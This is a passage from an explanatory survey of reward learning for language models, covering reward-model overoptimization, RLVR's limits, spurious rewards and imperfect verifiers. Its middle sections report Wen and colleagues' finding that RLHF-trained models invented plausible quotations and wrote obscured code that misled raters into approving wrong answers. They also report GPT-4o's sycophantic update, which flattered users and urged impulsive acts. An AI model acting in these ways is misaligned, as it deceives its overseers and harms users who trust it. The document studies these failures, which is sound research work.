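points. If the noise varies half as much as true quality, a gain of 3 points in the score is a real gain of 2. Noise of this sort wastes effort, but it cannot make true quality fall. The decline needs another cause, and the researchers think it is mainly that training pushes responses outside the range on which the reward model learned. The earlier score that rose with the length of a bridge summary would fail in this way.

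More comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating old comparisons helped less than adding new ones. Guessing gives an average loss of 0.693. One pass through 8,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655, while four passes through 2,000 lowered it only to 0.684. If the 2,000-comparison threshold applied to professional work, the 486 expert rankings in the last section's \$10,000 budget would be too few to train a useful reward model. The backflip experiment needed only 900 comparisons, so the threshold probably depends on how varied the task is.

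The drift penalty helped less than its usual justification suggests. In these experiments it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although the team warns that this could depend on the settings. Collecting fresh comparisons as the model changes, as Meta did for *Llama 2*, has stronger theoretical support. If a run covers distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, each with a new reward model and the same constants, the formula predicts an additional gain of $\beta d \log k$. With the invented constants, five rounds over a distance of 3 would add 2.4 points. The team did not test this prediction, and the gain cannot keep growing indefinitely as rounds get shorter.

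DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. Correcting for length during training did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeated Gao's design with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. It also added noise to the preferences, which Gao's labels did not have. A new curve, based on the square root of a logarithm, fit well across model sizes, noise levels and optimization methods, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the original fits suggested.

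All of these experiments take some judge's labels as correct. They measure how a reward model departs from those labels, so they cannot detect cases where the labels are wrong.

### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied that second gap with tasks where they knew the right answer and their raters did not. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The team hired 35 raters for this task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. For the programming task, it hired 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own tests.

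The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For reading, they used two reward models. One was trained on judgments that people made, without a time limit, of arguments about such passages. The other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two chatbots. There were too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so the programming reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. They chose this rule because raters in a pilot study had relied on simple tests, writing an average of 2.4 per program. The rule's correlation with raters' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between raters (0.63).

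Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments, but raters approved more outputs. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judged arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
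| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, raters' accuracy fell from slightly above chance to below it. They found the task hard from the start, so the experiment shows what happens when raters are already near their limit. It doesn't show that the same training would mislead people on questions they can easily check.

The raters' comments suggest how they were misled. After training, the reading model invented more plausible quotations and statistics and argued more consistently for its wrong choices. Programs became harder to read, so raters depended more on running tests, and incorrect programs often passed every test a rater wrote. One program that passed all of its rater's tests passed only 26.8% of the full set for its problem. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the rater's first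 test.

Wen and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. Raters worked at least as hard on the trained models' outputs, and in each experiment between 71% and 90% of them made more errors, so the result did not come from a few careless people. When the team used the same procedure to train models on true correctness, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled raters far less, which points to the flawed reward as the cause. The results can be explained without any intention to deceive on the model's part, because convincing wrong answers could earn the reward. The experiments do not show whether specialists with unlimited time would have done better.

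### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of April 27 and began restoring the old version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces GPT-4o's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favor agreeable responses. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused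 too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed only the user ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how much they contributed.

The update also got past OpenAI's tests. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none that could have delayed a release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive results from users. A trial based on users' approval has the same bias as a reward based on it, so it was a poor way to catch this fault. The testers' judgment was partly independent, and OpenAI says it should have paid closer attention to them.

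Silver and Sutton's distinction between grounded rewards and prejudgement helps explain why ratings from real users weren't enough. Users who give a thumbs-up usually haven't acted on the response yet. Someone encouraged to quit a job may be pleased that evening and regret quitting a month later, but the rating records only the first reaction.

### Whether judging is easier than doing

These failures cast doubt on the premise that judging is easier than doing, and the premise is false as a general rule. For example, it is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a single word, but no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop.

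The famous examples of problems whose solutions are easier to check than to find, such as factoring 8,051, come from a class that mathematicians define by how easy solutions are to check. They show only that checking is usually easier than finding when solutions are easy to check. Everyday examples are selected in a similar way, because people prefer to delegate work whose results they can inspect. Reviewers also find it easier to criticize a paper than to write one partly because nobody expects them to catch every error.

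Defenders of the premise reply that a judge doesn't have to accept every submission. A customer who asks for a program that stops can reject one that is too complicated to understand, and ask for a simpler program or a proof that the original stops. On this view, we should compare doing a task with checking work that the author has tried to make easy to check.

This reply works less well if the author gains from errors that the judge misses. A program may look simple and still contain a trap. RLHF creates this pressure even without a malicious author, because it reinforces whatever the judge scores highly, including mistakes the judge cannot see. Rankings also give raters no way to reject both responses. Raters could favor the clearer response, which would train the model to produce clearer work, but Wen's experiment shows that this doesn't happen automatically. In it, the reward depended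 on passing simple tests, and the programs became less readable.

A stronger reply is that a flaw can be easy to see once someone points it out. An expert may take weeks to find a security hole in a large program, but once it is described, others can often confirm it by carrying out the attack. Laypeople can often understand the tricks in entries to deceptive-code contests after an explanation, which tends to support this reply. The skeptics answer that people would rarely notice the flaws that are hard to recognize, so a lack of known examples proves little. They add that a developer usually wants to know that a program has no flaws, and confirming one flaw does not show that no others remain.

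Researchers can partly test this disagreement by measuring how much time and expertise people need to confirm a true claim about a flaw in a program. The test should use programs where running the code eventually shows whether the flaw is real. If the time stays short as programs become more sophisticated, raters can still judge them accurately as long as something reliably points out the flaws. Several researchers have tried to train models to point them out.

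### Models that help raters find mistakes

OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to write criticisms of code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded what was wrong. They then ranked several criticisms of the altered code, and OpenAI used the rankings for RLHF. Planting the bugs gave the contractors something definite to look for. When they ranked criticisms of unaltered code, they agreed less often, and models trained only on those rankings did much worse.

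CriticGPT found many more of the planted bugs than contractors working alone, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example. For errors that ChatGPT made naturally, contractors preferred model-written criticisms to human ones 63% of the time. People who started from CriticGPT's comments and edited them wrote more complete reviews than people working alone. Their reviews included fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own, but more than those of unassisted people.

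The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT training examples, mostly not involving code, that one contractor had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, people reviewed the response again with the criticism in view, and in 24% of these cases they found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second raters who saw no criticism gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of flawless-rated responses. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only responses the critic had flagged. They show that the critic can direct people to mistakes an earlier rater missed, but not that it makes raters four times as good at finding them.

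More complete reviews should lead to more accurate rankings, but McAleese and colleagues did not test this or train a model on the assisted judgments. They say the ideal experiment would compare models trained by RLHF with and without a critic's help, but that it was too expensive. They also warn that a critic may remove some human biases while introducing new ones. If every rater reads comments from the same critic, they may all miss what it misses, and their errors would no longer be independent. Rater agreement would probably rise, but as with length, this would not show that raters were more accurate.

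McAleese and colleagues cite other work that measured accuracy directly. In some of it, people assisted by models answered multiple-choice questions more accurately than either people or models alone. In a study of debates between models over passages the judges had not read, judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. This suggests that a stronger model can make a judge better informed if another strong model argues the opposite side, so this kind of help might continue to work as models improve. Both kinds of test used questions with known answers, however, and Wen and colleagues note that most work on such assistance had not tested it on errors that training had made misleading.

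To test whether a critic's help keeps pace with the models, researchers could combine the two designs. They would train a series of increasingly capable models, each against raters who have a critic about as strong as the model. They would then measure how often the raters approve wrong answers on tasks whose true answers they cannot see. If that rate stays level or falls as the models improve, the help is keeping pace. If it rises along with overall approval, Wen's result has recurred even though the raters had a critic. The researchers would also need a control group without a critic to separate the effect of the help from any change in task difficulty.

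The researchers would have to take the measurement after training, since a critic that catches most errors in today's outputs may miss those that remain once a model has been trained against it. They should also count how often raters accept a false criticism, because a critic that objects to everything would lower approval of right answers as well as wrong ones. For tasks like the bridge summary, they could plant factual errors in good summaries and see whether assisted raters find them. Planted errors would not cover the less definite faults of real summaries, such as emphasizing the wrong facts. CriticGPT's developers had the same concern about how closely inserted bugs resemble natural ones.

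## Whether checked reward adds abilities the base model lacked

An accurate checker avoids the mistakes that human raters make, but it can only reward solutions that the model produces. Skeptics infer that RLVR makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, but teaches it to solve few or no new ones. If they are right, the base model limits what RLVR can achieve, even with a perfect checker. Defenders of RLVR answer that a model can build on its successes, as AlphaZero did in chess and Go.

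### Where the base model overtakes the trained one

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) provided the skeptics' main evidence in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RLVR by pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. For mathematics, they tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six benchmarks, from the school problems of GSM8K to the 2024 AIME, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They also tested programming and visual reasoning, where the starting models had already had some post-training.

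To estimate pass@k, the team made $n$ attempts at each problem, counted the $c$ correct ones and calculated

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the probability that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. If 2 of 256 attempts are right, pass@1 is 0.8% and pass@128 is 75%.

The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The pattern was the same in programming and visual reasoning.

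Longer training increased the contrast. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's scores over the course of a GRPO run, measured on 821 test problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

By the end, the model solved nearly three times as many problems on its first attempt, but about 43 fewer in 256 attempts.

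Pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls if training improves the model on problems it already solves fairly often but makes it worse on problems it rarely solves. Suppose the base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.01%. Average pass@1 rises from 10.5% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from 96% to 51%. Training also makes a model's output less varied, which explains part of the drop at large $k$. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, it still solved fewer problems than the base model at large $k$.

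The evidence that checked reward removes abilities is less consistent than the evidence that it doesn't add them. In a comparison of six reinforcement learning algorithms, models trained with three of them scored 0.1 to 0.6 points above the base model's pass@256 on the same Omni-MATH test. Models trained with all six scored slightly above the base model's pass@256 on MATH-500, which was already 96.2%.

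Results on individual problems also suggest that training added little. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one part of a programming benchmark, the starting model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model missed. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, though this analysis covered only two problems.

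By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed well above its base model as $k$ grew. Yue and colleagues conclude that demonstrations from a stronger model can add new reasoning patterns, while current RLVR methods do not. They suggest that better exploration or longer interaction with an environment might change this result.

### Problems that give no signal

The way GRPO computes advantages may explain the missing gains. When every attempt in a group fails, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. This is most likely to happen on problems just beyond the model's ability.

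Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, calculate how often a group of $G$ independent attempts contains both a success and a failure, which GRPO needs in order to learn anything from the reward:

$$q = 1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

At a pass rate of 1 in 256, all 8 attempts in a group fail about 97% of the time, since $(255/256)^8 \approx 0.97$.

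| Pass rate | Pass@256 | Groups of 8 that give a signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 100% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 100% | 57% |
| 1 in 100 | 92% | 7.7% |
| 1 in 256 | 63% | 3.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 23% | 0.8% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

Many problems that count as solvable by pass@256 contribute almost nothing to training. A developer who samples ten groups of 8 answers to a problem with a pass rate of 1 in 256 has a 73% chance of getting no correct answer. Updates from easier problems also change the same weights and can make the rare correct answers even less likely.

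The zero arises because GRPO compares each attempt's reward only with the others in its group. PPO compares each reward with a learned prediction, so it can still make failed attempts less likely. But 80 wrong attempts provide little information about what a right one would look like, and PPO did about as well as GRPO in the comparison of algorithms.

Yue and colleagues add a reason why luck rarely helps a language model find rewards. There are so many possible texts that the model finds rewards only by staying close to what it learned in pretraining, since most departures produce nonsense. A Go program that starts from random moves can find good ones by chance because the number of moves is limited.

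This explains why RLVR might stall but doesn't prove that it must. When every attempt in a group fails on a hard problem, the model learns nothing from that problem, but practice on easier ones could still raise its pass rate on the hard problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Researchers disagree about how much of this transfer occurs.

### Rewards that carry no information

Some gains from RLVR don't require correct rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the usual checker with progressively worse ones. The model initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

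| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of 50% | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Training with random rewards improved the model almost three quarters as much as training with correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the improvement they produced must have come from something the model could already do.

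Shao's team found that one such habit was writing Python code. Before training, the model did this in 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output itself. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and at most 35% of the time without it. After training with the spurious rewards, it wrote code in around 90% of its solutions or more. Starting each response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the score by 15 points without any training.

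Random rewards can strengthen a habit because of GRPO's clipping rule. With a clipping limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach the upper limit of 1.08, but the rule stops a decrease at 0.72. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, so on balance, tokens that were already likely become likelier. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that clipped updates from random rewards mainly change how varied the model's output is.

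Spurious rewards did not help most other models. Llama and OLMo models stayed about level or got worse, and OLMo models improved substantially only with correct rewards. In the revised abstract of February 2026, Shao and colleagues say that Qwen models can show large gains even from random rewards, and that these gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements."

Memorized test questions may explain part of the difference. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and gave the right answer for 53.6%. The corresponding figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, the Qwen model completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

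Wu's team then generated random arithmetic expressions that no model could have memorized. On these, correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards made training unstable, and rewards for wrong answers quickly damaged the model. The team reports that training with correct rewards took the model past its earlier ceiling. Elsewhere in the study, the team treats a model's pass@16 as a plausible ceiling. If it used the same standard here, the result is weaker evidence of a new ability than a gain at pass@256 would be.

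*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the shortcut inside the network and identifies layers that appear to switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, it treats every question the model got wrong before training and right afterward as leaked, which assumes that the model did not learn to solve any of them legitimately.

These studies undermine a common kind of evidence for RLVR, a higher pass@1 for a Qwen model on a familiar test. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that researchers claiming better reasoning should at least show that the trained model beats the original prompted with a few worked examples, which requires no training. Correct rewards still had a clear advantage on the 2025 AIME, whose questions were newer than the models' training data, while the other rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Correct rewards also affected the model's use of Python differently.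 It rose at first and then fell as the model's reasoning in words improved, which Shao and colleagues take as a sign of real learning.

### What pass@k can and cannot show

A correct final answer at large $k$ may be a lucky guess. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. The chance of at least one correct guess is 23% in 256 tries and 64% in 1,024. A model that narrowed the answer to 50 candidates without solving the problem, then guessed among them at random, would succeed within 256 tries more than 99% of the time.

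To check whether correct answers came from guessing, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems by hand. On GSM8K, they looked at questions that a model answered correctly less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For the 2024 AIME, they first removed problems that seemed easy to guess. The base model then had a valid solution for 5 of 6 problems, leaving aside one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. These samples are small, but they suggest that guessing doesn't account for the whole result. Results on programming problems support the same conclusion, because a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

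Another response is to count an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are right. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) introduces such a measure, CoT-Pass@K (CoT stands for chain of thought). The paper argues that RLVR favors correct reasoning even though the checker tests only the answer, and that this explains the conflicting results of earlier work.

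The two measures can disagree. Suppose the base model gets the right answer 2% of the time, with valid reasoning in 10% of those cases, and the trained model gets it 1.5% of the time, with valid reasoning in 80% of those cases. The base model is then right more often, even though the trained model reaches the right answer through valid reasoning six times as often (1.2% of attempts versus 0.2%).

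| Model | Right answer | Right answer and reasoning | Pass@256 | With valid reasoning required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2% | 0.2% | 99% | 40% |
| Trained | 1.5% | 1.2% | 98% | 95% |

The base model scores slightly higher when only the final answer counts, but much lower when the reasoning must also be valid. If another language model judges the reasoning, its mistakes affect the second score. Even a clear lead in valid solutions wouldn't prove that training had added an ability, since the base model in this example still reaches the answer through valid reasoning 40% of the time.

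Failing 256 attempts doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. Cai and colleagues calculate that a model with no success in 256 independent attempts could still have a pass rate of up to 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. Yue's team acknowledges that even a program typing random characters would write a correct proof if given enough attempts. Saying that a model lacks an ability can therefore only mean that its pass rate is too low to matter at some stated number of attempts.

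A high pass@k also helps in practice only if something can pick the correct attempt from the others. That is realistic for a formal proof or a program with thorough tests. But a user with a new mathematics problem and no answer key would have 256 solutions and no way to choose between them, so a model with a higher pass@1 may be more useful even if the base model solves more problems in 256 attempts.

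### Longer training and combined skills

Defenders of RLVR argue that the skeptics stopped training too soon. According to Cai and colleagues, *ProRL* (2025) found that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model solves. Longer training alone did not help in Yue's experiment, where pass@256 kept falling through step 450. If both results are right, the difference must lie in the controls or the choice of tasks. Yue's tests offer only a partial hint about which. Making 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8 raised pass@128, while adding a small penalty for drifting from the starting model lowered it.

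A more specific proposal is that RLVR can teach a model to combine skills it already has. A model might be able to multiply and subtract but never use the result of one operation in the other, as the pencil problem requires. If training taught it to do so, it would solve problems it couldn't solve with either skill alone.

Yuan and colleagues reported this kind of result in a 2026 paper whose title describes models learning new skills "by composing old ones." *Select and Improve* (2026) found that the result depended on whether the models' demonstrations included composed problems. The experiment used chains of small algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Some models were trained on demonstrations that included chains of two problems, and others only on single problems. Both groups were then trained with RLVR on chains of three to five. The models trained on pairs improved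 substantially on the longer chains, while the others did not improve, although they could solve each part.

The zero-advantage argument probably explains this. A model that gets each part right 90% of the time would finish a chain of four 66% of the time if it passed its results along correctly. If it never passed them along, it would almost always fail, and RLVR would have almost no successes to reinforce. A few demonstrations of pairs supplied the first successes, and RLVR then extended the skill to chain lengths the demonstrations hadn't covered. *Select and Improve* acknowledges that its result is in tension with Yuan's, in which the separate skills were enough. Yuan's models may have occasionally combined skills before training.

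*OMEGA* (2025) reports less transfer. Its models practiced separate mathematical skills and often reached more than 69% accuracy on each, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that required two skills together. The exceptions were closely related pairs in which the models had practiced both skills enough. On problems that needed a different strategy from the one they had practiced, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

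These experiments suggest that RLVR can extend a combination into a longer chain once the model has begun to make it. That is a larger gain than the skeptics accept, because a five-part chain may have been practically out of reach at the start, though it is smaller than the analogy with AlphaZero would imply.

### A few demonstrations at the edge

Cai and colleagues tried to supply the missing first successes directly. They trained five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on about 1,950 competition problems, in three rounds. In each round, the model first attempted every problem 256 times, repeated with three random seeds, to find which problems it solved easily, rarely or never. A teacher model then wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 problems that the model solved rarely or had just failed to solve. They trained the model on these solutions with SFT, then trained it with GRPO on problems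 of suitable difficulty.

The table gives each model's pass@256, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. "Ordinary RLVR" is GRPO without the teacher or the curriculum.

| Model | Before | Ordinary RLVR | With demonstrations and curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6 | 48.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1 | 66.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 56.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 49.0 | 34.0 | 56.0 |
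| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0 | 36.9 | 40.8 |
| Mean | 49.0 | 48.5 | 58.8 |

Ordinary RLVR lowered mean pass@256 by 0.5 points, while the full method raised it by 9.8. Across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, ordinary RLVR raised pass@256 in seven, lowered it in six and left it unchanged in two, with changes ranging from −18.2 to +24.4 points. The skeptics' result therefore did not hold for every model. Qwen3-8B gained 14 points on average from ordinary RLVR, and did better with it than with the teacher on two of the three benchmarks.

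Before training, the five models together failed on 538 problems, and after training they solved 226 of these. Some of that would have happened by chance, because even an unchanged model will sometimes solve a problem in a second set of 256 attempts that it missed in the first. But chance would also produce about as many new failures as new successes. The reported totals imply only 38 new failures, so most of the gain is probably real.

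No model needed more than 103 teacher solutions over the three rounds. If these made the difference, the demonstrations gave the models a new but unreliable skill, and the checks then made it more reliable. Even this few solutions could matter because, under the formula for $q$, raising a problem's pass rate from zero to 1% raises the share of useful groups from zero to 7.7%.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the teacher solutions, because every model that followed the curriculum also received them, and no model received them without further reinforcement learning. The choice of problems, the extra SFT or their combination could be responsible for the result. The paper doesn't name the teacher, so readers can't tell how much stronger it was.

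Some of the scores before training look too low to reflect what the models could do. Three of the five models started at 0% pass@1 on the 2024 AIME, including both based on Qwen3-8B. In the distillation comparison described earlier, Qwen's developers started from a model that scored 55% on the same test. The paper doesn't state how long a response could be. If the limit was short, it would have cut off long solutions before they reached an answer, and part of the improvement may be learning to finish in time. The two AIME tests also have only 30 problems each, so 10 points on either test is 3 problems. The paper's tables are inconsistent in places. One gives the final Qwen2.5-7B a pass@1 of 63.9% on MATH-500, while another gives 46.1%.

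### A test that would separate the two views

Frontier results in mathematics, such as Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős (September 2026), cannot by themselves settle whether checked reward adds new abilities. A model that solves a problem no person has solved cannot have memorized the solution, but it may have combined methods its base model already used occasionally. To find out, researchers would need to give the base model thousands of attempts at the same problem, but the developers of the leading closed models don't release their base models. Those developers also train with demonstrations, rankings and checks together, so a success would not show which method was responsible.

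R1-Zero would be a better case, because RLVR was its only post-training and its base model is publicly available. Its large gain on the 2024 AIME was measured on single attempts. To see whether RLVR added abilities, we would need to compare how many of the problems R1-Zero and its base model each solve, with valid reasoning, in 1,024 attempts. Yue's team tested no model larger than 32 billion parameters, which left out R1-Zero.

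A decisive experiment would use a base model with open pretraining data, such as OLMo, and newly generated problems whose intermediate steps a program can check. This would rule out memorized questions and lucky guesses. Researchers would run the base model perhaps 100,000 times on each problem and keep the problems it never solved. If 100,000 independent attempts at a problem all fail, the model's pass rate on it is very probably below 0.003%. At the 5 cents per attempt assumed earlier, this would cost \$5,000 per problem, although a small model would be cheaper.

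They would then train copies of the base model in five ways, with the same total compute:

- ordinary RLVR on problems the base model sometimes solves
- RLVR that starts with easy problems and moves to harder ones
- SFT on a few dozen demonstrations of problems near the limit
- the same demonstrations, followed by ordinary RLVR
- the same demonstrations, followed by RLVR that moves from easy to hard

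The researchers would hold out the problems that the base model never solved and use them as the test. If the skeptics are right, copies trained only with RLVR should almost never solve them, however long training lasts. If a copy trained without demonstrations solved some of them 10% of the time, its pass rate on those problems would have risen more than 3,000-fold, which would be hard to describe as merely drawing out what the model could already do. If only the copies trained with demonstrations improved, comparing SFT alone with SFT followed by RLVR would show how much the checks added. The researchers should repeat the experiment on several model families, since Qwen and Llama responded so differently to the same rewards.

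## What happens when the automatic check is wrong

A checker can make two kinds of mistake. A false rejection denies reward to correct work, such as the pencil solution that ends in "six". A false acceptance rewards incorrect work, as when a program that only searches for the digit 6 accepts the answer 16. Both slow training, but false acceptances do more damage on hard tasks, where the model produces far more wrong answers than right ones.

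### Why false acceptances matter most on hard tasks

Suppose a checker rejects 5% of correct rollouts and accepts 5% of incorrect ones. If the model's true pass rate is 10%, then 1,000 rollouts include 100 correct ones and 900 incorrect ones. The checker rewards 95 correct rollouts and 45 incorrect ones, so 32% of the rewarded rollouts are wrong. At a true pass rate of 1%, there are 10 correct rollouts and 990 incorrect ones. The checker then rewards 9.5 correct rollouts and 49.5 incorrect ones on average, so 84% of the rewarded rollouts are wrong.

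In general, if $p$ is the true pass rate, $a$ the rate of false rejections among correct rollouts and $b$ the rate of false acceptances among incorrect ones, then

$$\text{share of rewarded rollouts that are wrong} = \frac{(1-p)\,b}{p\,(1-a) + (1-p)\,b}$$

The table shows this share for the checker above and for two improved versions of it.

| True pass rate | 5% error each way | False rejections cut to 0.5% | False acceptances cut to 0.5% |
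|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 32% | 31% | 4.5% |
| 1% | 84% | 83% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 98% | 84% |

Removing 90% of the false acceptances changes the result a great deal, whereas removing the same share of false rejections barely changes it. The errors also affect which tasks the model learns from. With GRPO's groups of 8 and a true pass rate of 1%, the original checker accepts a correct rollout in about 7% of groups, but it accepts at least one rollout, correct or not, in about 38%. Roughly four in five of the groups that produce an update therefore reward only wrong answers.

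With these figures, the model can still learn to produce correct work, because a correct rollout has a 95% chance of reward and an incorrect one only 5%. If the accepted mistakes have nothing in common, training reinforces correct work consistently and each mistake only rarely. But if the mistakes share a feature that the model can learn to produce, training can reinforce that feature.

### How accurate real checkers are

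Programs that check mathematical answers by matching them to a reference answer mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used programs on responses to problems from four training datasets. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest dataset. They rejected equivalent answers such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours".

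False rejections also became more common as models improved, because stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers are more complicated to compare. On general science questions, one of the programs accepted only 47% of correct answers. GPT-4o judged which answers were correct, and it agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of 1,000 responses.

*TinyV* (2025) looked for false rejections in an existing mathematics dataset and found that the most common causes were differences in language, formatting and notation. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites *TinyV*'s finding that over 38% of the responses a program had marked wrong were right. That is a share of the rejected responses, so it does not mean the program rejected 38% of correct answers.

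The 99% figure also depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a checker accepts 86% of correct answers, and 99% of what it accepts is correct when 80% of the model's answers are correct. It must then accept about 3.5% of wrong answers. If only 1% of the model's answers were correct, the same checker would give about four in five of its rewards to wrong answers. Simple answer-matching programs probably do better. Cai's team found that a rule-based program made 52 false rejections and no false acceptances on 500 items from MATH-500.

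Language models used as checkers make more of the second kind of error, false acceptance. On the same 500 items, one made 168 false acceptances and 81 false rejections. All four models that Cai and colleagues trained had lower average scores when the rewards came from a language model than when they came from the rule-based program. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 29.6% with the language model and 41.1% with the rule-based program.

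A software test suite may reject a working solution because it requires a detail the task never mentioned, or accept a broken one because it misses a case. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 real software problems in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified and found that at least 59.4% of those 138 had tests that reject correct solutions. It published the results in February 2026, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

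The audit covered the 27.6% of the benchmark's problems that models often failed, which are the most likely to have faulty tests, so its percentage of faulty problems cannot be applied to the other 362. The audit alone shows that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or about 16%, were faulty. When a developer trains on similar problems, tasks on which a strong model never earns reward may be broken rather than hard.

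### When the errors are random

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, deliberately introduced errors into the check to see how many the training could withstand. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 short programming problems, each with three tests. Each time a problem came up, they decided at random, with a set probability, whether to reverse every test result for the whole group of attempts, so that passes counted as failures and failures as passes. They then measured the trained model with the accurate tests.

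| Probability of reversing a group | Loss compared with accurate rewards |
|---|---|
| 5% to 20% | Less than 1 point |
| 25% | 1.4 points |
| 30% | 2.0 points |
| 40% or more | Substantial |

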